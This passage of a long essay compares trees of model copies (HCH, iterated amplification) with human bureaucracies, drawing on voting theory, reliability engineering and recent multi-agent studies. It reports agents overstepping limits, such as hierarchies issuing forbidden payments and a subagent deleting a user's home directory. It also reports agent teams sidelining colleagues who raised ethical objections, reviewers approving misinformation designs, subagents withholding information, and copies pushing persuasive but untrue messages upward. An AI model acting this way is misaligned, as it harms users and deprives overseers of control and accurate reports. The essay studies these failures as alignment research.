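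Wentworth answered that the team couldn't tell, by watching HCH work, whether it was asking the right questions. An answer that ignores an important question looks complete to someone who hasn't thought of that question. So he argued that the team shouldn't expect to find gaps by using HCH if it couldn't foresee them without HCH. He noted that people have the same difficulty with their own reasoning, but have no better alternative to it.

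This conclusion is too strong, because recognising a missing question is much easier than thinking of it. If the buyer asked a thousand copies "What have we forgotten?" and one of them mentioned the four-lane road, the buyer would immediately see that it mattered. HCH can therefore help its user find some of the questions they failed to ask. But it can't guarantee that they have found them all, which is a serious problem if a single omission could be disastrous.

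### Who pays for the checking

Collman separated two claims that Wentworth might be making. The first was that even a tree devoted to robustness would give wrong or misaligned answers. The second was that developers of a real system couldn't make it robust enough and still compete with less careful developers. Collman found the second claim much more plausible, and concluded that the comparison with bureaucracy is a better argument against iterated amplification than against HCH.

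If every parent asks each question three times, the bottom level of a ten-level tree becomes 3⁹ = 19,683 times as large. Ideal HCH can ignore the extra work, but no real organisation could. Iterated amplification is in between, because it adds one level per round of training and the trained model stands in for everything below. Asking three times then roughly triples the work in each round, without multiplying it again at every level. Collman likewise said that extra care need only multiply the human training time by a constant. But he didn't think amplification could support most of the arrangements he would first consider for HCH, such as whole scientific communities, because they do a great deal of work before anyone tackles the actual question.

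### Rohin Shah's differences

In the 2022 discussion of Wentworth's criticism of HCH, Rohin Shah listed several differences between a tree of copies and a human bureaucracy. The first was that typical people in typical bureaucracies don't seem to share the organisation's goals, whereas he was imagining an AI system that simply tries to do its task. He expected identical copies to have less office politics in any case.

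Wentworth asked why imitations of people would be any different from people. He was thinking mainly of selection, which happens regardless of what anyone intends. For example, a copy deep in the tree might ignore its task and report that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, with an argument attached. If the argument persuades every copy that reads it, it will reach the top whether or not it is true. A larger tree produces more such messages, and the most persuasive ones get furthest. Adding checkers helps little if the same argument persuades them too.

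Shah next pointed out that designers need to teach a protocol only once, and Wentworth accepted this difference. Shah also pointed to size. If each agent can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. He thought the approximation would probably be rather poor, but that something so large could use strategies unavailable to any human organisation. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He allowed that they might suddenly improve at some enormous size, but said people could claim that about anything. Shah conceded that size is a reason for optimism only if larger groups of copies do at least slightly better than smaller ones, which he expected because of the other differences.

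He later added that the outside world imposes rules on large organisations that small teams can ignore, and that HCH would presumably escape those rules. Another commenter suggested that safety requirements might similarly burden an AI system. Shah mostly disagreed, because developers would design those requirements much more carefully.

### What voting can and cannot fix

Larger groups do better than smaller ones if their members' mistakes tend to cancel out. Suppose each copy gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question 10 per cent of the time, at random. If a parent asks three copies and takes the majority answer, it is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong. The probability of this is

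3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8 per cent. More votes soon make mistakes very rare.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of questions mislead every copy, as the word "safe" did in the house search. The other mistakes are random, and a single copy is still wrong 10 per cent of the time overall.

| Copies voting | Majority wrong if all errors are independent | Majority wrong if 5% of questions mislead everyone |
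|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 5.1% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.0% |

Adding more votes cannot bring the last column below 5 per cent. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a general theorem that as a committee grows, its error rate approaches the share of questions on which its members are more likely to be wrong than right. Voting makes a wrong answer more likely on those questions. For example, if each copy has a 60 per cent chance of being wrong, a majority of nine is wrong 73 per cent of the time.

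A related formula estimates how many independent voters a committee is worth. If *n* members make errors with an average correlation of *γ*, the committee is worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*γ*)

independent voters, which never exceeds 1/*γ*. In the last column of the table, the correlation is about 0.47, so even a million copies would be worth only about two independent voters.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

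Engineers faced a similar problem with early computers, which contained thousands of parts that sometimes failed. The mathematician John von Neumann lectured on the problem in 1952 and published the lectures in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. He treated error as an essential part of computing that any theory of it had to include.

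One of his basic components takes three versions of a signal and outputs the majority. Suppose each incoming version is wrong with probability *η*, independently of the others, and the component itself gives the opposite of the right output with probability *ε*. The outgoing signal is then wrong with probability

*ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*η*² − 2*η*³).

If a single signal passes through 100 parts that each reverse it 1 per cent of the time, it is wrong at the end 43 per cent of the time, little better than a coin toss. With majority components that fail equally often, the error rate settles at about 1.03 per cent, however many steps there are. This works only if each component fails less than one time in six. It also triples the number of parts needed at every step, so von Neumann developed a method called *multiplexing* that needs fewer parts. A bundle of wires carries each signal, and "restoring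 organs" repeatedly reset the wires that disagree to match the rest.

This is a reply to Williamson, whose model of control loss has no step that restores a damaged message. Gács (1986), describing reliable computation, similarly notes that stored information decays unless something actively maintains it. If copies of Hugh vote at every level, errors in their answers need not grow with the depth of the tree. But von Neumann's signals have only two values, so it is obvious when two agree, which is harder to tell with reports on a neighbourhood. He also made a "simplified probability assumption" that parts fail independently, which is not true of copies of one person.

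The economist Raaj Sah considered whether such results apply to organisations in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (1991). A theorem by Moore and Shannon shows that enough unreliable components can form a completely reliable system, but Sah thought it was of little use to organisations because it requires infinitely many components, at infinite cost. Ideal HCH avoids this objection but not his other one, that people communicate imperfectly. They distort what they pass on and can contaminate each other's judgement. Sah concluded that an organisation might never make perfect decisions even if its staff cost nothing. Wei Dai raised this issue three decades later by asking why free labour and a shared goal wouldn't be enough.

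### Three agents and a vote

In 2016, Christiano noticed that dividing work makes it less reliable if one bad decision can spoil the result, and that each round of amplification could multiply the risk again. He proposed alternating these rounds with a step called *reliability amplification*, which makes an agent more reliable but somewhat less capable.

In the procedure, three agents talk for a while, then each proposes an action and votes for every proposal it approves of. The proposal with the most votes wins, with ties broken at random. Let *ε* be the small chance that an agent is bad. The probability that two or more of the three are bad is about 3*ε*². The probability that exactly one is bad is about 3*ε*, and if the group then chose at random, it would pick the bad proposal a third of the time. The overall chance of a bad choice would be about *ε*, the same as for a single agent. The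 scheme therefore helps only if good agents can recognise each other, or good proposals, better than chance.

In the best case, two good agents always defeat a bad one. Even then, the error rate falls only if it starts low enough. Suppose each round combines ten decisions, any of which can spoil the result, and then applies the three-way vote. An initial error rate of 0.1 per cent falls to 0.03 per cent after one round, but an initial rate of 1 per cent rises to 2.6 per cent after one round and 13 per cent after two. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but not certain, that the gains would outweigh the losses. If they didn't, he wrote, cascading failures could be fatal to attempts to build a powerful, aligned agent out of weak ones.

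He also explained that ordinary redundancy isn't enough because sensible people can propose different good plans, whereas calculators should all give the same sum. If the agents that choose good answers can't agree on which of 99 to support, a single bad answer may still win 1 per cent of the time. Long projects are harder, because once the group adopts one agent's plan, the others can't take over unless they understand it. Debate also leaves less time for thinking, and an unusually clever bad agent could dominate it.

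A commenter objected that combining three identical agents is useless, and Christiano agreed that the method needs the agents to fail independently. He defined a good agent as one that behaves well on every input, and treated weaknesses on particular inputs as a separate problem, *security amplification*. Taking "safe" to mean a low burglary rate is a weakness of that kind. The wording of the question causes the mistake, so three good copies of Hugh would probably all make it and approve each other's reports.

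### One veto or one champion

Checkers can reject something good or accept something bad. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies how an organisation's structure affects the balance between these two mistakes. In the paper's *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if everyone in a chain approves it. In a *polyarchy*, people judge projects separately and one approval is enough. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) adds committees, which can require any number of approvals between one and all.

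Suppose each copy accepts 90 per cent of good proposals and 20 per cent of bad ones, and three copies review each proposal:

| Approvals needed | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 73% | 0.8% |
| Two of three | 97% | 10% |
| Any one | 99.9% | 49% |
| Any of these rules, if the copies always agree | 90% | 20% |

The best rule depends on how common bad proposals are and how harmful each mistake is. A buyer making a shortlist should require only one approval, since someone will look at the houses again. Someone deciding whether to carry out a powerful AI system's plan should probably require unanimous approval. Such a strict rule can also reject good proposals. In Ought's film-review experiment, a similar rule rejected more than half of the true claims.

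If the copies think exactly alike, as in the last row, three checkers do no better than one, and the choice of rule makes no difference. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, proved that any committee of fixed size approaches this result as its members' errors become perfectly correlated. Partial correlation also makes a unanimous vote less effective at blocking bad proposals and a single supporter less likely to rescue a good one.

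### A million steps without a mistake

In one experiment, language models used voting to solve a puzzle of more than a million moves without an error (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). The puzzle was the Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, a model working alone had gone wrong within a few hundred moves.

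Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate agent, a fresh call to the small model GPT-4.1 mini. The agent received a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the resulting position, which went to the next agent. For every move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. It also threw away answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these often signaled confused reasoning. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

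Let *p* be the chance that one answer is right, *k* the lead required and *s* the number of steps. If only one wrong answer competes with the right one, and errors are independent, the chance of completing every step correctly is

(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)^(−*s*).

Each extra vote in the lead makes a mistake many times less likely, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With answers that are right 99 per cent of the time, the formula gives:

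| Lead required | No errors in 1,048,575 steps | No errors in 1.1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 votes | almost never | almost never |
| 3 votes | 34% | almost never |
| 4 votes | 98.9% | 0.001% |
| 5 votes | 99.99% | 89% |
| 6 votes | over 99.99% | 99.9% |

The last column has about as many steps as cousin_it's ten-level tree has nodes. With a lead of six votes, that tree could tolerate copies getting one question in a hundred wrong, instead of one in about ten billion, and would need about six answers per question. Redundancy can therefore handle a very large number of random slips with relatively little extra work.

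But the experiment left out the part of HCH that people argue about most. The researchers supplied both the strategy and the definition of a step, and they describe the experiment as a test of execution, not insight. The positions of the disks contain all the information the next agent needs, so an agent can't misunderstand the purpose of a move in a way that matters. Agents that choose the same move also give identical answers, which makes votes easy to count.

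Splitting the task so finely was also essential. If one agent had to make 100 moves, each with a 99 per cent chance of being right, the whole sequence would be right only 37 per cent of the time. Two agents would seldom produce identical sequences, so the system would need far more answers before one answer got ahead. Meyerson and colleagues calculated that the cost rises exponentially with the number of steps per agent.

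Meyerson and colleagues have begun to test a version in which agents also propose ways to divide a task and vote on the proposals. Early results on multiplying large numbers were promising, though there are already well-known ways to break multiplication into smaller steps. They leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can divide finely enough, or for which finding the division would take too much computation. Wentworth's main objection to HCH is that most hard problems are like this.

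### How often models make the same mistake

Errors in the puzzle were unusually independent. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, it never got the same step wrong both times. But some steps in the full run were much harder than others for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

On questions that require judgement or knowledge, models agree on wrong answers much more often. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a multiple-choice test. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. The more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even if the models came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026),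 models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best model's 90.5 per cent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from or contradicted the other. The majority view of 100 people was taken as the right answer. The nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent voters, compared with 5.79 for human annotators. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items, close to the invented 5 per cent in the voting table. Their combined vote was right on 72 per cent, against about 94 per cent if their errors had been independent. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of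 that gap.

These panels contained different models, but a tree trained by iterated amplification would use one model throughout, which would make voting less effective. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and computer code. For repeated answers from the same model, the median correlation between errors was 1.00, and a vote of three had almost no benefit. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), which used models to represent voters, Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99 per cent of the voters.

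Li and Hai found an average correlation of about 0.6 between models from different families. By their formula, an infinitely large committee with that correlation would still be wrong 14 per cent of the time if each member were right 80 per cent of the time.

Nobody has measured the correlation between copies of one person, but it should be closer to the correlation between copies of a single model than to that between different people. In his work on political power, Sah compares a society to an investor, whose returns vary less if several managers each look after part of the money. This suggests a further danger for HCH, which is like an investor with only one manager because its staff, though there may be a billion of them, are all copies of Hugh and would share any blind spot he has.

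### Making the copies disagree

The obvious remedy, having the copies approach a question in different ways, may not work. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes a test of this idea in competition mathematics, where each attempt at a problem was given its own strategy, such as trying small cases or working backwards. This didn't work, and using a more capable model mattered much more.

Counting votes also wastes information, since a minority can be right for reasons the majority would accept if it read them. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) recommends examining the reasoning behind each answer instead. Collman's critics would do this, and a copy told to look for a particular fault may see what it missed when answering. But if Hugh made a mistake because a question never occurred to him, that question may not occur to him as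 a critic either.

Different people have different blind spots, which is a reason to use a team as the "human" in HCH, as Collman suggested. Evidence from outside the tree would help even more, because one experiment can show that every copy is wrong. A commenter asked Wentworth whether HCH would still go badly if its members worked in a laboratory and could test many of their subquestions, and he said he would be a lot more optimistic. Without experiments, he expected copies of himself to spend a huge share of their effort on staying in touch with reality. He thought they would probably be alert enough to resist ideas that spread only because they are persuasive, but he was much more pessimistic about most other people.

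How much this helps depends on what people can test. A computer can check a formal proof regardless of how many copies believe it, and the house-buyer can walk from Eastfield to the school and find the four-lane road. But nobody can safely carry out an AI system's plan to see whether it would be catastrophic.

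## How do teams of language-model agents fail?

Developers now build teams of language-model agents that divide a job, exchange messages and combine the results. These teams are the closest thing to HCH in use. Often the same model fills every role, and each agent has only the information in its instructions and messages. No agent has a salary or a career, so if a team fails the way an office does, ambition and rivalry for promotion can't be the reason.

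The comparison has limits because a language model is not a copy of a person, and its training may have given it habits that Hugh lacks. Developers also write the agents' roles, so a team that acts as a software company may fail in the ways real companies do partly because it is imitating them.

### Fourteen kinds of failure

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 full records (traces) of teams' attempts at tasks, mostly in programming and mathematics, from seven popular systems for running teams of agents. Failure rates ranged from 41 to 86.7 per cent across the systems, but each system had different tasks, so the rates can't be used to rank them.

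Six experts read 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and developed categories of failure as they read. Three of them then independently labelled some of these traces and revised the definitions until they mostly agreed. OpenAI's model o1 labelled the full collection. In a test against the experts, 94 per cent of its judgements matched theirs, but it missed about a quarter of the failures they had marked.

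The result was a list of 14 failure modes in three groups. Faults in the system's design made up 44 per cent of the recorded failures, breakdowns between agents 32 per cent, and poor checking 24 per cent. Most of the modes have a rough equivalent in an office:

| Failure | Share of failures | Closest equivalent in an office |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating finished steps | 15.7% | Duplicated work |
| Reasoning one way and acting another | 13.2% | None; this is a fault in one worker |
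| Not recognising that the task is finished | 12.4% | A committee that outlives its job |
| Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% | Instructions that lose their force |
| Checking incorrectly | 9.1% | Inspecting the wrong thing |
| Checking too little or not at all | 8.2% | Rubber-stamping |
| Drifting away from the task | 7.4% | Goal displacement |
| Guessing instead of asking | 6.8% | A clerk who guesses what a form is for |
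| Stopping too early | 6.2% | Closing a case too soon |
| Losing earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8% | Lost files |
| Restarting the conversation for no reason | 2.2% | None |
| Ignoring another agent | 1.9% | Ignoring another department |
| Disobeying the assigned role | 1.5% | Overstepping one's post |
| Withholding information | 0.9% | Withholding information |

Some of these failures only loosely match bureaucratic ones. For example, offices often duplicate work because two departments don't know about each other, whereas an agent may repeat a step it took itself a minute earlier.

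Withheld information is the rarest failure in the table, but it is probably undercounted, because a reader can only notice an omission if the trace shows that the agent had the information. In one case, an agent in charge of a phone service knew the required username format but didn't tell its supervisor. The supervisor didn't ask, and the login kept failing. Checks of the wrong thing are easier to spot. ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company, wrote a chess program that passed review because the code compiled. No agent had checked the program against the rules of chess, and it didn't work.

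Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair ChatDev. The agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended discussions before the "CEO" agent had agreed. The researchers rewrote the roles so that only the senior agent could end a conversation, and told the checking agents to look for unusual cases. The success rate on a set of programming tasks rose from 25.0 to 34.4 per cent. A second change, which sent work back for revision until the "CTO" agent was satisfied with the reviews, raised it to 40.6 per cent.

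They take this as evidence that many failures come from poor organisation and that better models alone won't be enough. But there were only 32 tasks, and the team went from solving 8 to 11 and then 13. On a standard set of programming exercises, the two changes raised the success rate only from 89.6 per cent to 90.3 and 91.5. Most of the traces came from models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 generation, so the percentages in the table are probably out of date. Newer studies use stronger models and isolate one kind of failure at a time.

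### Facts that stay with one agent

A group can have all the facts it needs and still decide wrongly if its members discuss only the facts they all know. Psychologists have long studied this failure in people, and Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave the same kind of puzzle to language models in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*.

In one puzzle, four agents choose a place to shelter in an emergency. All of them know that West City has well-stocked hotels, that East Town has volunteers, and that North Hill has only a school with little privacy. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't. One knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire has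 blocked the truck. The agents can rule out the bridge and the tunnel only by combining these facts.

Across 65 such puzzles and 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for a single agent with all the facts. People also struggle with these puzzles. On three of them, discussion raised the accuracy of human groups from 12.5 to 38.5 per cent, while people who had all the facts scored 60.4 per cent. For GPT-4.1, discussion raised accuracy from 0.8 to 23.3 per cent, against 73.3 per cent with all the facts. Discussion closed about half of the gap between the initial and full-information scores for people, and about a third of it for the model.

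The agents could use the missing facts once they had them. On 18 of the puzzles, GPT-4.1 groups were right 3.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers put all of each agent's facts into its first message, accuracy rose to 92.6 per cent. A short procedure raised it to 80.0 per cent, although nobody had told the agents that their information differed. Each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the favourite might be wrong, and the group voted after two rounds.

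This is encouraging for HCH, because a parent could require the same procedure from its children. But an agent in the shelter puzzle had only eight facts to disclose. A copy that has spent fifteen minutes on Eastfield has learned far more than it can report, and it has to guess which parts its parent doesn't know.

An orchestrator can also fail to learn bad news from its subagents. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of AI search, describes an orchestrator that asked a subagent for growth figures from the World Bank's website. The site blocked automated visitors, but the subagent didn't report this, and the orchestrator kept repeating the request. Another orchestrator rejected a subagent's correct finding that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, because it remembered the year as 2022.

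### Splitting the difference with an expert

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested whether teams defer to a member who knows more. They used a classic exercise in which a group imagines it has crash-landed on the Moon and ranks 15 items by usefulness. One agent in each team of four received NASA's reasoning about the items. After discussion, the team's ranking had 79 per cent more error than the expert's own. Telling the team who the expert was didn't help, as its ranking still had 82 per cent more error than the expert's. In one discussion, the expert explained that a heater was of little use because spacesuits already control temperature, and another agent proposed ranking it eighth as a compromise.

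Some of these teams were four copies of one model, and the expert differed from the others only in what it had read. A branch of HCH that has worked out something new would be in the expert's position. But the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, were small, and human teams usually defer once they know who the expert is, so copies of Hugh might do better.

Pappu and colleagues tested teams of stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on five sets of test questions. On four sets, the teams did only slightly worse than their best single member. On the fifth, a set of mathematics problems, they scored 63 per cent against the best member's 73.5. The paper reports shortfalls of 6.3 to 41.1 per cent, which look more damaging because they are measured against an ideal team that always picks a right answer if any member has one.

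The habit of compromise can also protect a team from bad advice. When the researchers told one agent to sabotage the team's ranking, the ranking hardly got worse, because the other agents averaged the bad advice with their own views, as they had done with good advice.

### Two programmers and one program

Programming is a useful test of cooperation because a computer can check whether the parts work together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents different features to add to the same program. The features were compatible but affected the same parts of the code. Each agent worked on its own copy of the program and could message the other. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 per cent of the time, roughly half the rate of one agent adding both features. In a smaller test, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 with three and 30.0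 with four.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication. Their messages reduced clashing edits but did not raise the success rate. One pair agreed exactly which lines each would change but never discussed what values the code should use.

The researchers looked for the causes by reading 50 failed attempts. In 42 per cent, one agent had clearly described its work and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32 per cent, an agent didn't do what it had promised. Only the remaining 26 per cent were failures of communication itself, such as an unanswered question. Copies of Hugh would probably predict one another better than these agents did, which would help with the most common cause.

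A later study used a stronger model and a harder situation. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, gave two agents requests from two different developers. For example, one developer might want a list sorted without regard to capital letters, and the other might want the option of sorting it in reverse. Each agent rewrites the same line of code in a way that works alone, and the two versions conflict. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.8:

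| Arrangement | Both requests met when the edits conflict | Both requests met when the parts must fit together |
|---|---|---|
| One agent has both requests | 62% | 86% |
| An orchestrator has both and delegates each | 58% | 77% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents who can exchange messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two agents who can exchange messages and see both requests | 56% | 83% |

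Opus 4.8's messages were more relevant than those in the earlier study. When the edits conflicted, 88 per cent of the conversations dealt with the right piece of code, and 59 per cent reached a definite agreement. But the agents left about a third of the messages unread, and they read fewer than a quarter before starting to edit. Some pairs agreed on a good design, but then each agent left the other to combine the work.

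Showing each agent the other's request helped far more than letting them talk. This supports the idea that a parent in HCH should tell its children what the rest of the work is for. The orchestrator is the arrangement most like HCH. With Opus 4.8 it did nearly as well as a single agent, but with six combinations of weaker models and software it did worse, averaging 46 per cent against 60 when the edits conflicted.

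Information about other agents' work can also cause trouble if it comes without the reasons for that work. When agents took turns on the same code, giving them a record of who had changed what doubled the share of handovers in which they overwrote each other's work, from 15 to 30 per cent. Agents with the record often compared earlier changes with their own instructions and removed those changes as mistakes. Without it, they sometimes treated the same code as part of the program and built on it.

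### The goal arrives without its limits

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term *goal drift* for cases where a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall task. One example is an agent that checks answers and rejects any that leave the slightest doubt, so the team never finishes. This is the same failure as Merton's goal displacement, but he thought careers produced it, and these agents have no careers.

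Delegation can also preserve a task's goal but lose the limits on how to reach it. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 600 office tasks in which the user asks for some work but reserves authority over certain actions. In one, the agents should check and prepare supplier payments, but nobody may issue a payment until the user approves. The tools for issuing payments are available throughout.

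A single agent took a forbidden action in at most 1 per cent of tasks. The rate was 2.7 per cent with one level of supervisors above the workers and 19.8 per cent with three. The deeper hierarchies also finished slightly more of the work. They had more agents and handovers as well as more levels, so the experiment doesn't show which of these caused the increase in forbidden actions. Networks of agents with no supervisor took forbidden actions in fewer than 1 per cent of tasks but completed less of the work.

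Xu and colleagues compared two remedies. Checking every action against the user's original request reduced forbidden actions for all the models, and completion fell by only 1.6 percentage points. Passing a list of permissions down the hierarchy blocked so much legitimate work that completion fell by up to 36.3 points. The better remedy resembles Collman's suggestion that HCH should forward the original question, but it requires less reading because only the checker, rather than every copy, has to read the question.

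Such failures have already happened outside the laboratory. Xu and colleagues write that in July 2026, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI confirmed the incident.

Agents can also pick up a wrong goal from the work they inherit. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise the profits of a simulated investment fund while other messages urged them to reduce emissions. The older GPT-4o-mini gradually drifted towards cutting emissions, but the newer models kept to the goal for 30 rounds. When the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, several continued in its direction. In a longer test, where the right goal changed partway through, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new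 money accordingly, but kept the shares that their predecessor had wrongly bought.

In a tree of identical copies, no copy has a weaker predecessor, so this exact failure shouldn't occur. But a copy that continues another's notes could similarly correct the next step and leave the earlier mistakes in place.

### Are groups of models less ethical?

HCH's defenders rely on every copy having good values. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good values in each agent are enough. It compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 working alone with a team of agents that all used the same model.

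In ten of the twelve tasks, the model acted as a consultancy and wrote a business proposal. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. One client is a regional bank that wants higher profits, a goal that the lender Countrywide had pursued through discriminatory loans. The other two tasks were to write software that recommends news articles, where false stories attract more readers, and software that chooses which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

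The teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. For the proposals, ethics meant following Anthropic's published principles for the model. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams gave the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agent's. Single agents refused more often, but about 78 per cent of the gap in the automatic scores remained when the researchers left out the refusals.

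Dividing the work seems to have caused much of the difference. Agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, while agents responsible for financial projections or web searches did their part without considering them. An agent working alone always saw the whole proposal and always considered the ethics. The narrow agents had the same values, but nothing in their part of the work prompted them to apply those values, as with the copy that looked up Eastfield's burglary rate.

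The teams also worked around agents that raised concerns or refused to take part. The other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, so the final proposal came from those that had agreed to help. Copies of Hugh might likewise disagree about whether a task is acceptable if each sees a different part of it. A parent that collects only the useful replies would then discard the objections without meaning to.

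Reviewers did not reliably help either. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a method that would recommend as much misinformation as possible. The agent reviewing it had already written a more balanced method, but approved the proposal without comment.

### Bad prompts or weak models?

Some of these failures came from clumsy instructions that a competent designer would improve. The short procedure for sharing facts raised GPT-4.1's accuracy more than twentyfold. General advice helped much less. Agents told to share all their information were still well below the accuracy of a single agent with all the facts, and Khatua and colleagues found that better prompts helped their programming agents only slightly. Each successful repair addressed a specific fault that the researchers had already diagnosed. This fits both Shah's hope that copies could learn a good protocol and Wentworth's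 complaint that somebody has to know beforehand what the protocol must cover.

The other possibility is that stronger models will simply stop making these mistakes. Shen and colleagues repeated their experiment with the newer Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how far the teams scored below a single agent on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
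| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The gap nearly disappeared in two of the three settings, although most of the teams' business advantage disappeared with it. In the news task, the newer model behaved better both alone and in a team, but the gap stayed the same. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone.

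Xu and colleagues also compared a team of strong agents with a team of weaker agents led by a strong one. The mixed team took forbidden actions in 12.5 per cent of tasks and the strong team in 0.6 per cent. Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to coordination rather than to the strength of the model, but this comparison suggests that the workers' strength matters a good deal.

An agent that does a task well alone may do it badly in a team. Li and colleagues found that the models that reasoned best with all the facts were not reliably the best at sharing them. In the programming study with Opus 4.8, most of the single agent's failures came from writing code that didn't meet the requirements. When two agents failed on conflicting requests, each half usually worked on its own but the combination failed. When agents could run the official tests as they worked, a single agent with all the tests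 succeeded 98 per cent of the time, while two agents, each with the tests for its own half, succeeded 38 per cent of the time.

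## When do hierarchies of AI agents beat a single agent?

Teams of agents usually use far more computing than a single agent, which might do just as well with the same resources, so the fairest comparisons give both the same amount of computing. Anthropic reported in 2025 that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, cites this figure in recommending that developers start with one agent.

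### The case for a single agent

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, base their argument on a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let *Y* be the right answer to a question, *C* everything a single agent has read and worked out, and *M* the messages that a team would make from *C* and pass between its members. Then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

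where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. An agent that has *C* could always write *M* itself and then do whatever the team would have done with it. So if it makes perfect use of its context, it can't do worse than a team that works from summaries.

Tran and Kiela tested this with five kinds of team on questions that require linking several facts. With 500 thinking tokens in total, a single agent averaged 39.0 per cent, compared with 38.0 per cent for agents that debated and 34.2 per cent for a team that split each question into parallel subtasks. At larger budgets, the single agent was also either best or statistically tied for best. Teams led only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

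The theorem doesn't settle the question for HCH, because no copy of Hugh has *C*. A copy with fifteen minutes can't read everything the tree has found, let alone use it perfectly. Tran and Kiela likewise expect teams to become competitive when a context is so long or noisy that a single agent uses it badly. But the theorem supports part of Wentworth's complaint. One person who could think for a million years and forget nothing would do at least as well as a bureaucracy working from summaries of the same thoughts.

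*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) contrasts this argument with a proof that a team's relative advantage grows without limit as a task needs more successive steps. The two results rest on different assumptions about context, communication and computing. The paper also models the choice between asking many copies and letting one agent think for longer. As with voting, adding copies can't remove the failures they all share. A large enough group of copies does better than a single agent if those shared failures are rarer than the mistakes the single agent would still make however long it thought. Copies of Hugh probably share most of their failures, so giving one copy more time may often help more than adding copies.

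### Six tasks and five arrangements

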